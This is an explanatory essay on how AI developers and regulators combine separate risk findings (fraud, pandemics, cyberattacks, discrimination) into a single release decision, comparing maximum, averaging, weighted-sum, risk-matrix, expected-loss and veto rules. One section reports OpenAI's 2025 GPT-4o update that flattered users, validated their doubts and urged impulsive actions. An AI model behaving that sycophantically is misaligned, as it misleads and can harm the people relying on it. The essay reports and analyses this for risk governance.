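# Combining separate AI risk assessments into one deployment decision

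## The decision and the terms it uses

Risk aggregation is the combination of several separate risks into one overall judgement. By the time an AI developer is about to release a new model, it has usually assessed the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, fraud, discrimination and bad advice. Each assessment has its own specialists and tests, and often its own scale. Whoever decides on the release needs a way to turn all these findings into a single yes, no, or yes with conditions. Any method for doing this is an aggregation rule, even if nobody has written it down.

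Formal limits on these dangers are recent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless mitigated (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The leading developers now have "frontier safety frameworks", company policies that link test results to safeguards and release decisions. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of these policies with international risk management standards. It finds that responsibility often lies with a named officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or with a group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and that decisions usually pass through senior management as well.

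### A release meeting

Such a meeting about a new general-purpose chatbot might begin with the biology team reporting that the model gives a would-be attacker little help. The cyber team is satisfied with the safeguards. The team that looks for signs of loss of control found nothing alarming, and the model does better on discrimination than its predecessor. Then the fraud team reports that the model writes persuasive scam messages in thirty languages and that the company's filters catch only half of the requests for them.

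Three people may agree on every finding and still disagree about releasing the model, because they combine the findings differently. One wants to hold the model back until the filters work. Another points out that every other result is good and that the model will help millions of honest users. A third asks why fraud, which costs people money, should stop a release when the company has already accepted a tiny chance of far worse biological harm.

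OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a decision of this kind that went wrong. In April 2025, the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The automated tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout, and later said that releasing it was the wrong call.

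The failure happened partly because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and partly because of its rule about which findings could stop a launch. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. The testers' unease was therefore one consideration among several, and the others outweighed it. Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. The episode shows that changing the rule can matter as much as changing the tests, but it is weak evidence for blocking rules in general, because a company that stopped for every vague doubt would also hold back many harmless updates.

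### Risk, residual risk and overall risk

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity. An example is a one-in-ten chance that criminals will use a model to steal $50 million within a year. Koessler and colleagues use the word this way, following the international guide on safety standards. ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO 31073 unchanged. The difference can cause misunderstandings, because the broader definition includes the benefits of a release in its risk, while the narrower one leaves them until someone decides how much harm is worth accepting.

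Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If filters stop nine in ten requests for scam messages, the residual risk of fraud comes from the one in ten that gets through. According to a note in the ISO vocabulary, residual risk can also contain unidentified risk, which here means anything the fraud team didn't think of.

Overall risk is the judgement on all of a system's residual risks taken together. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants may find the remaining risks of sex discrimination, leaking personal data and mistakenly rejecting good candidates acceptable individually. It still has to decide whether the three together are acceptable. European law makes this an explicit duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the AI Act provision set out on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must be able to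 judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. The article doesn't give a method for judging the overall residual risk.

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. A chatbot that explains a scam already described on many websites adds little. Choosing the baseline for this comparison is difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists several in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the fraud team compares the model with last year's version and the biology team compares it with a search engine, their results aren't directly comparable. And if the baseline moves with each release, every release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

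### Two kinds of limit

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues describe a possible AI threshold under which the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They do not specify either number, but other industries have set numerical thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, or about one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

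British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, many industries apply the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, which requires an operator to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

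A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, such as give a person with little training working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Capability is used as a proxy for risk because testers can measure it more easily, but whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds as a matter of principle, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, at least until risk estimates become more reliable.

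Risk thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons can share a unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, so a committee can set them at the same level and compare the remaining risks. Capability thresholds have no common unit, so a company may unintentionally set its limit for persuasion at a much higher level of risk than its limit for autonomy. Two results "below the threshold" may then involve very different amounts of danger. In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether the tiers within a single company's framework correspond to equal levels of risk.

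Both kinds of limit need a safety margin, a distance kept below the limit to allow for error. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin that covers improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that developers often leave such margins out.

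### Where the combining happens

Older industries manage risk in a sequence that the 2026 paper divides into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The imagined chatbot can go through all five.

In planning, the company decides what it is assessing and what will count as acceptable. ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, advises organisations to consider at this point how they will account for combinations and sequences of several risks. The company should therefore choose an aggregation rule at the start, before anyone has seen a result. Companies have strong incentives to argue, in hindsight, that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give this as a reason to choose limits early, and it applies equally to the choice of an aggregation rule.

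Identification produces the list of dangers. Any danger missing from the list will also be missing from the total, as sycophancy was at OpenAI. Most company frameworks start from a fixed list, and the criteria for inclusion can be narrow. OpenAI's framework, as the 2025 memo describes it, covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or beyond remedy. Ordinary fraud and discrimination would be unlikely to meet all five conditions. A company that uses such a list has already partly decided how much frequent, moderate harms should count.

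During analysis, specialists estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They combine evidence at this stage, but not risks. The fraud team, for example, has to reconcile its automated tests with reports of past incidents and the opinions of outside experts. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2025 that frameworks often leave even this step implicit.

In the standards, "evaluation" means comparing the estimated risks with the limits set at the planning stage. AI developers use the word for testing a model, which the standards treat as part of analysis. The company first asks whether each risk is acceptable, then whether the overall risk is. The second question requires combining the separate findings into one. The ISO 31073 term for this is "risk aggregation".

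If the company judges the risk unacceptable, it mitigates the risk and repeats the assessment. The second assessment has to cover more than the risk the company tried to reduce. For example, storing and scanning users' conversations reduces fraud but increases the risk to privacy, so the earlier finding on privacy no longer holds. Once the company judges the risk acceptable, it still has to choose how to release the model. It can open the model to everyone at once, widen access gradually, or restrict it to approved users, and each choice changes the risks it has just added up.

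### The missing step

Established standards offer several ways to reach the overall judgement, from a weighted sum of the individual risks to methods that account for links between them. They also include the principle "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a worse result on one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues, in their April 2026 paper, found little comparable in AI. Developers' frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time. They often omit the step of combining risks and the criteria for doing so, or leave them implicit.

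Separate risk assessments are hard to combine partly because the harms differ in kind. They include money lost to cyberattacks, deaths from biological or chemical weapons, a slow loss of public trust, and violations of rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Some cannot be measured at all, and one may make another more likely. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that it is especially unclear how the individual results should inform the overall judgment, and in particular whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. They class the criteria for overall acceptance as an open problem and propose no solution.

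Their evidence consists of published policies and research literature, so it cannot show how a committee behaves in private, where a settled habit may take the place of a written rule. The 2025 memo points to the same conclusion, but the two papers share several authors, so the memo is not an independent check.

A framework that treats risks one at a time also, in a sense, already contains a rule for combining them. If the company may not release while any risk is above its limit, one bad result stops the release, however good the other results are. The European Union's Code of Practice works this way for what it calls systemic risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reads the Code as saying that providers should go ahead only when every one of these risks is at an acceptable level. A risk-by-risk test doesn't settle what to do when ten risks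 are each just under their limits and nobody has asked about the sum.

### Two questions and four positions

The disagreement in the imagined meeting involves two separate questions. The first is whether risks may offset one another, so that good results on biology and cyber, or large benefits to users, can make up for a bad result on fraud. The second is how much extra weight, if any, to give a rare catastrophe.

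Two invented risks illustrate the second question. One model carries a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people. Another gives bad medical advice that kills ten people every year. The usual way to put the two on one scale is expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For the first model this is 0.00001 × 1,000,000, or ten deaths a year, the same as for the second. Someone who goes by expected loss alone has no reason to prefer either model, and many people find that hard to accept. The choice matters in practice because attention and money for safety are limited. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places the strongest current pressures in misuse and crime, information integrity, and critical systems, and treats catastrophic and existential risks as a separate class.

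An answer to one question does not fix the answer to the other. A person who allows offsetting may still count a catastrophe at five times its expected loss. A person who refuses all offsetting may set every limit at the same number of expected deaths, whatever the size of the event. Four positions have grown up around the two questions:

- The veto position is that one risk above its limit should block a release, whatever the other results.
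- The weighing position is that lower risks elsewhere, or sufficient benefits, can justify accepting a worse result on one risk.
- The catastrophe-weighted position is that a rare disaster should count for more than its expected loss, because of its scale or because nobody can undo it.
- The equal-weight position is that a given amount of expected harm should count the same whether it comes from one rare disaster or from many ordinary injuries.

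## Rules for combining several risk scores

Someone who holds any of the four positions still needs an aggregation rule. Most of the common rules can be written as a short formula. Some require only categories such as "low" and "high", while others require points, or probabilities and dollar amounts.

### An example with four risks

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a general-purpose model with four residual risks. All figures are fictional and cover one year.

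| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Near certain | $200 million | $200 million |
| Bad medical advice | Near certain | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $100 million |

The expected losses add up to $500 million, and the model's benefits to users are worth $2 billion. The calculation treats "near certain" as a probability of 1 and puts a money value on deaths and injuries.

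In about 99 years out of 100, neither the cyberattack nor the pandemic would happen, and the fraud and bad medical advice would together cost $300 million. The bad advice, the cyberattack and the pandemic have the same expected loss, although the pandemic would cost 100,000 times as much as a year of bad advice. Any rule that ranks these three differently must therefore depend on something besides expected loss.

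### Maximum, average and weighted sum

In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of n separate risks, a higher score is worse, and R is the overall result. The maximum rule takes the worst individual score as the overall score:

R = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

If the overall score R is the highest individual score, a model that scores 2, 2, 2 and 5 gets the same R as a model that scores 5 on all four risks. Low scores don't offset a high one, so a limit on R is a veto rule, under which any one score above the limit blocks deployment. The company only needs to know which of two results is worse, but it has to make that comparison across different risks as well as within each one. This is difficult when the scores come from capability tests with no common unit.

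The average gives every risk an equal share:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Averaging gives the model with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 5 a combined score of 2.75, because the three low scores offset most of the high one. The average also depends on how many dangers the company assesses. If the company adds a fifth danger that hardly applies to the model and scores it 1, the average falls to 2.4, although the model is no less dangerous.

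A weighted sum lets some risks count for more than others:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights w₁ to wₙ usually add up to 1. Schmitz, Mock and colleagues (2024), in *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks*, give the example of a chatbot whose stakeholders weight reliability and bias heavily and transparency lightly, because they regard harmful or discriminatory answers as worse than unexplained ones. The ratio between two weights determines how much one score must improve to offset a decline in the other. If bias has a weight of 0.4 and transparency 0.1, a four-point improvement on transparency offsets a one-point decline on bias. Whoever sets the weights has to be willing to accept that trade at every level of bias, including the worst.

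### Why averaging categories goes wrong

Averages and weighted sums assume that the distance between scores means something. The standard account of when this is so comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguished four types of scale: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Ratings such as low, medium and high are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances. A company may number them 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2 and 5 would preserve the order equally well. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's argument that people should use only statistics that stay the same when they switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers.

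Averaging ordinal ratings can rank the same two models differently depending on which numbers stand for low, medium and high. Suppose model A is rated medium on both fraud and cyber, while model B is rated low on fraud and high on cyber. If the ratings are numbered 1, 2 and 3, both models average 2. With 1, 2 and 5, A averages 2 and B averages 3, so A looks safer. With 1, 4 and 5, A averages 4 and B averages 3, so B looks safer. Taking the maximum ranks B as riskier under any numbering that keeps the order, because B's worst rating is high and A's is medium.

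Some statisticians rejected Stevens's restriction, arguing that the mathematics behind statistical procedures makes no assumptions about types of scale. Stevens's own wording was mild. *Frequently Asked Questions About Level of Measurement* quotes him as calling the computation of means from a rank order "of questionable propriety". Even so, if the company averages the scores to choose between models A and B, its choice will depend on a numbering that nobody can justify.

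A scoring formula can still be useful if people check it against results. The Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple linear scoring models with validated predictions can outperform intuition. A bank can check its formula against thousands of past loans, but a company assessing pandemic risk has no comparable series of outcomes.

### A benchmark that changed its rule

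MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has used two rules for the overall grade in its safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes the earlier one. Thirteen chat models answered 43,090 prompts covering seven hazards, including hate, violent crimes and weapons of mass destruction. An automated classifier marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe answers determined a grade for each hazard, from low risk to high risk. The overall grade was the worst of the seven. The developers chose this rule to reduce the chance of overstating a model's safety.

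Five of the thirteen models received the worst overall grade, high risk, but only three of them were high risk on every hazard. The developers warned against reading these early grades as meaningful signals about safety, so the results are useful mainly as an illustration of the rule.

Version 1.0, which *AILuminate* (2025) describes, pools the answers to all prompts instead. The overall score is the percentage of all answers that break the benchmark's rules, and MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

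S = (unsafe answers / all answers) × 100%

S* = S / S(reference)

A model is "Excellent" if S is at most 0.1%. Otherwise it is "Very Good" if S* is at most 0.5, "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5, "Fair" from 1.5 to just under 3, and "Poor" at 3 or above. Each hazard gets its own grade in the same way.

The change can greatly affect a model's overall grade. Suppose a benchmark has ten hazards with equal numbers of prompts, and the reference system gives 1% unsafe answers on each. A new model gives 0.5% on nine hazards and 6% on the tenth. Its pooled score is 1.05%, so its overall grade is "Good". Under the earlier rule, it would have been "Poor", because the model's rate of unsafe answers on one hazard is six times the reference system's rate.

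Pooling is a weighted sum in which each hazard's weight is its share of the prompts. That share may be unrelated to the hazard's severity. In version 0.5, 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts concerned hate, because the developers had inserted the names of many protected groups into the same templates. Only 2,290 concerned weapons of mass destruction. If MLCommons had pooled those answers, hate would have carried 63% of the weight and weapons of mass destruction 5%. Pooling also counts every unsafe answer equally, whether it contains an insult or instructions for a weapon. The 2025 paper lists a graded scale as a possible improvement.

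MLCommons intends the overall grade to help people without technical training decide whether to release or buy a system. It also publishes a grade for each hazard, so readers can see where a system is weak. The overall grade measures how often a model responds unsafely to a set of single prompts, not how much harm those responses would cause. The classifier's errors can be large enough to give a model the wrong grade, and the benchmark doesn't cover expert attackers or bias.

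### Twelve public frameworks

In their 2024 comparison, Schmitz and colleagues looked at what other public frameworks do. They reviewed the entries in the OECD's database of AI policies for countries with at least five laws or other official policies on new technologies. They also searched the websites of the European Commission, Parliament and Council for "AI assessment" and went through frameworks that earlier reviews had found. They excluded company documents, purely academic proposals, lists of principles, and questionnaires with no way of evaluating the answers. This left twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes.

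Schmitz and colleagues found three quantitative rules among the twelve:

- Two frameworks take the maximum. They are the "criticality pyramid" of Germany's Data Ethics Commission and a framework by the Alan Turing Institute on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- A scoring system for describing how trustworthy an AI product is, known as VCIO, takes averages.
- One framework adds up some sets of scores and subtracts others.

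The remaining eight frameworks call for an overall judgement or for trade-offs but give no formula. Few frameworks provide one, even though the sample includes only those with some guidance on combining risks. The sample can't show how common such guidance is, and it doesn't cover AI developers' internal policies.

None of the three rules uses weights that change with the application. A tool for reading brain scans and a tool for recommending films would go through the same calculation, although a mistake about a stroke matters far more than a mistake about a film. The frameworks without a formula let assessors take the application into account, but two teams may then reach different results for the same system. Schmitz and colleagues see this as a trade-off between fitting the individual case and producing comparable results. They suggest that experts in each field set the weights for particular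 uses and possibly include the benefits as another item.

They acknowledge that their suggestion is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody has decided what the model is for. In the four-risk example, medical advice might need a high weight if the main customers are hospitals and a low weight if they are programmers. A company that releases the model to everyone has to choose one set of weights for all its customers.

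The frameworks also rely heavily on the kind of numbers Stevens warned about. Half of them tell assessors how to score at least some risks, but most of those scores are points attached to descriptions. In one framework, "little to no impact" on people's rights or freedoms earns 1 point and "moderate" earns 2. Few frameworks use quantities assessors can count, such as the number of people affected.

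### Points for risks and deductions for safeguards

The Canadian government uses an add-and-subtract rule for its systems that make or support decisions about people. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77.

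In its simplest form, an add-and-subtract rule is

R = (sum of risk points) − (sum of mitigation points)

The Canadian rule is more restrictive. The department deducts nothing from the raw score if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, and a flat 15% of the raw score otherwise. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (76% or more).

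The 80% threshold corresponds to 62 mitigation points. A system with a raw score of 96, or 57% of the maximum, belongs in Level III, "high impact", and stays there if it has 61 or fewer mitigation points. With 62, its score drops to 81.6, or 48%, and it moves to Level II, "moderate impact". Because the deduction is capped at 15%, a system with the maximum raw score would keep 85% of it and remain in Level IV, however good its safeguards were.

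The number of points available in each area acts as a weight, although the formula has no explicit weights. Questions about data can add up to 55 points and questions about the impact on people to 52. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31% of the maximum, which is only Level II. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but it shows how far low scores in other areas can offset severe effects on people.

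The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means a department that knows little about its system can get a lower risk score than one that has investigated its system thoroughly.

The level determines which precautions a department must take, such as peer review and human involvement in decisions, but does not by itself determine whether the department can deploy the system. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an earlier version of the questionnaire, covers a system that helps officials sort and prioritise claims. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, received no deduction, and was rated Level I,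 for which the rules required no peer review. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials in charge of the assessment tool call it a work in progress and have changed the scoring over the years.

### Likelihood times severity

Many organisations score each risk with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The usual score is the product of the two positions:

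sᵢ = likelihood score × severity score

A matrix with five steps on each side gives scores from 1 to 25. It scores each risk separately, so the company still needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the maximum or the average. Many companies skip that step and work down the list from the highest score.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) uses a matrix of this kind for public bodies that build, buy or run AI systems. A likelihood below 5% scores 1, and one above 80% scores 5. A financial loss of more than £1 million gets the top severity score. Teams may also add weights for the risks that matter most to them.

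All four losses in the example are far above £1 million, so they would all score 5 for severity. Fraud and medical advice would score 25 overall, while the cyberattack and the pandemic would score 5. The toolkit is meant for ordinary government projects, where a loss of £1 million may well be a disaster. But if a company used it for a frontier model, the severity score would not distinguish a loss of $100 million from one of $10 trillion.

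The company could keep the likelihood bands and widen the severity bands. It might give 1 to losses below $10 million, 2 to losses from there up to $1 billion, 3 up to $100 billion, 4 up to $10 trillion, and 5 to losses of $10 trillion or more. The scores would then be:

| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 × 2 | 10 | $200 million |
| Bad medical advice | 5 × 2 | 10 | $100 million |
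| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 1 × 3 | 3 | $100 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 × 5 | 5 | $100 million |

Medical advice now scores twice as high as the pandemic, although their expected losses are equal. It scores the same as fraud, which has twice the expected loss. There might be good reasons to rank medical advice above the pandemic, but this ranking comes from where the company drew its band boundaries.

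Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that risk matrices in general have these weaknesses. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give identical ratings to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. In the example, the pandemic would keep its score of 5 if its probability rose from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100, because both count as "below 5%". Its expected loss would rise from $100 million to $400 billion, but the matrix would still wrongly rank the pandemic below medical advice, which would score twice as high.

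Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, leading to worse decisions than random choice. For example, suppose a small matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. It rates a risk as low if both scores are low, and as medium if only one is high. Now suppose that likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard under consideration.

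A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 has an expected loss of 0.14 but a low rating, while a hazard with a likelihood of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65 has an expected loss of only 0.065 but a medium rating. In every pair of hazards from the two groups, the one rated low has the larger expected loss. Ranking these pairs by the matrix is therefore always wrong, whereas ranking them at random would be right half the time.

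Eight to Late (2009), discussing Cox's argument, points out that many situations combine likely small losses with unlikely large ones. The risks of a general-purpose AI model also follow this pattern, ranging from scam messages to pandemics.

Cox also found that the ratings are a poor guide to spending money on safety and that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because each has to interpret the categories. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) later added that working down a priority list may not select the most useful set of measures when their effects are correlated. Companies can also use colours inconsistently. In most of the papers examined in a review published by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, some red cells, meaning "unacceptable", stood for less risk than some yellow ones.

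The critics disagree about the remedy. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and recommends abandoning matrices for fully quantitative methods. Cox's results are mathematical, and he noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve real decisions. His results show that a matrix can mislead badly, but not how often committees that use one choose wrongly, partly because a committee may look beyond the score.

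The company can fix part of the problem by making each band ten times as wide as the one before, on both sides of the matrix, and adding the positions instead of multiplying them. This amounts to counting the zeros in the loss and subtracting the zeros in the odds. A pandemic with a loss of $10 trillion and a chance of 1 in 100,000 gets 13 minus five, or eight. The cyberattack gets ten minus two, and medical advice gets eight minus none. All three then have the same score, as they should if expected loss is the measure. But the company now has to decide whether the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, instead of just calling it "rare".

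### Expected losses and strict priority

A company that has probabilities and losses can drop the scores altogether and add up the expected losses:

E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p is the probability of each loss and L is its size. In the example, E is $500 million. If the company releases a model whenever its benefits exceed E, it will release this one, with a net benefit of $1.5 billion a year. It would also accept another $100 million of expected pandemic loss, which means doubling the chance of a pandemic, in return for more than $100 million in extra benefits.

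Adding up the risks in dollars avoids the arithmetic problems of averages and matrices. Dollars are on a ratio scale, splitting fraud into telephone fraud and email fraud doesn't change the total, and adding a negligible risk hardly changes it. But the company has to express every harm in the same unit. Schmitz and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kaminski, who argues that nobody can quantify violations of fundamental rights and that combining risks can lead to trade-offs in which harm to individuals is overlooked.

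The sum also requires a probability for every risk, and it treats a loss of $10 trillion as 100,000 times as bad as a loss of $100 million. People who think the larger loss is worse than that can give catastrophes more weight or use a measure such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Links between the risks don't affect the sum if each p and L already allows for them, but they affect the chance of several disasters in the same year.

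A strict order of priority goes to the other extreme and allows no exchange between risks at all. The company ranks its risks by importance and compares two options on the most important risk first. It looks at the next risk only if the options are equal on the first, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. For options A and B, with scores a and b on each risk in order of importance:

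A is better than B if a₁ < b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ < b₂, and so on down the list

Suppose the company ranks pandemic risk strictly above fraud and can also release a modified version of the model. The modification ends all the fraud but raises the chance of a pandemic from 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000. The modified version lowers the expected loss by $190 million a year, because it saves $200 million in fraud and adds $10 million in expected pandemic losses. Under the strict order, the company would still choose the original version because its pandemic risk is lower, even if the fraud cost a thousand times as much.

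The result also depends on how precisely the company measures risk. If it uses exact probabilities, two versions of a model will almost never tie on pandemic risk, so fraud and everything else on the list will almost never affect the decision. With the five likelihood bands from the matrix, both versions are "below 5%" for a pandemic, so the company compares them on fraud and chooses the modified version.

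## The case for letting one unacceptable risk block a system

A veto rule is less extreme than a strict order of priority. The company sets a limit for each risk, and a risk that stays under its limit leaves room for other considerations. If r is the size of each residual risk and t is its limit, the rule is:

Release only if r₁ ≤ t₁ and r₂ ≤ t₂ and … and rₙ ≤ tₙ

The formula doesn't include benefits. The company considers them only after the model has passed every risk assessment, when it decides whether the model is worth releasing.

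Suppose the company in the four-risk example sets a limit of one in a million a year on any event that would cost a trillion dollars or more. Only the pandemic is that large, and its chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the limit. The company therefore can't release the model, even though the benefits exceed the expected losses by $1.5 billion a year. The result would be the same if the benefits were a hundred times larger. Supporters of the veto rule have to explain why anyone should give up so much because of one risk. Their answer concerns both the harms and the people who make the decision.

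### Harms that success elsewhere doesn't repair

Averages and sums let a good result on one risk offset a bad result on another, even though the good result often does nothing for the people exposed to the other risk. A model that has become fairer to job applicants is just as likely as before to help someone start a pandemic. The benefits and the harm also tend to fall on different people. In the example, users share $2 billion of benefits, while many of the people who would die in a pandemic would never have used the model or agreed to its release. No developer could pay $10 trillion in damages afterwards.

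The rights-based argument is that a right such as equal treatment belongs to each person separately, so a gain for other people doesn't cancel a violation. Suppose recruitment software saves employers $50 million a year but wrongly rejects 200 applicants because of their ethnic origin. The savings may well exceed the lost wages, but they don't compensate the applicants or make their treatment fair.

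Kaminski's objection that combining risks can hide harm to individuals is part of her broader criticism, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), of treating AI's harms as risks to manage. She argues that risk regulation can disguise policy choices as technical ones and usually does little to compensate people who are injured. She also says it tends to focus on fixing a technology so that people can use it, rather than on whether they should use it at all.

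Her criticism only partly supports the veto rule. It is a reason not to let a total hide injuries to a few people. But a limit on discrimination is still risk regulation, because a company that tolerates one wrongful rejection in 10,000 has decided that some violations are acceptable. A limit of zero would avoid this, but it would block almost every system that helps make decisions about people, since they all make mistakes.

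Risk thresholds can reflect more than total harm. Koessler and colleagues note that thresholds draw mostly on the principle of utility, which concerns general welfare, but that their designers can add other principles. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

It is harder to set a numerical limit for violations of rights than for deaths. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act treats risks to fundamental rights on a par with risks to safety but sets no numerical limits for them. This leaves open how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, capability thresholds don't solve the problem, because a model's performance on tests doesn't reveal every risk to rights. For instance,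 whether recruitment software discriminates depends partly on how employers use it.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, offers one possible remedy. The memo suggests that risk managers describe representative harmful scenarios for risks that nobody can measure. The full scenario defines the highest tier, and partial signs of it define the lower ones. A company could then set a limit on discrimination without putting a price on it, although people would still have to agree on when a scenario has begun.

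### What the published texts require

Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, one unacceptable risk is enough to block a high-risk system. In the text published by the European Commission, the residual risk from "each hazard" must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk. A low risk to privacy therefore can't make up for an unacceptable risk of discrimination, and the test of overall risk can only add another reason to block the system.

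Under the article, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that will use the system. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand.

Article 9 forbids release only by implication, since a provider whose system has an unacceptable risk hasn't met the article's requirement. Teichmann accordingly concludes that a provider shouldn't deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures can't make its risk acceptable. However, paragraph 3 restricts the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which seem the best candidates for a veto.

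The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models in detail. It is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its drafters said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations it covers.

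A company that signs the Code promises to take these steps for what the Code calls systemic risks:

1. It defines measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. For risks outside a specified list, the company may use other criteria if tiers don't fit.
2. It explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
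3. It applies these criteria with a safety margin.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable.

"Proceeding" includes further development and use of the model as well as putting it on the market, so an unacceptable risk can also stop work inside the company. The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Depending on the case, it may have to restrict the model, keep it off the market, withdraw it, or recall it.

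The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't say how large it should be. The company must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose its limit is a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and outside experts have repeatedly scored 15 points higher with its earlier models than its own staff did. A margin for that error alone would lower the working limit to 45%. With a risk threshold, the company divides by the margin instead of subtracting it. If the company in the four-risk example thinks its estimate of pandemic risk could be ten times too low, it has to aim for 1 in 10 million to be confident of staying below 1 in a million.

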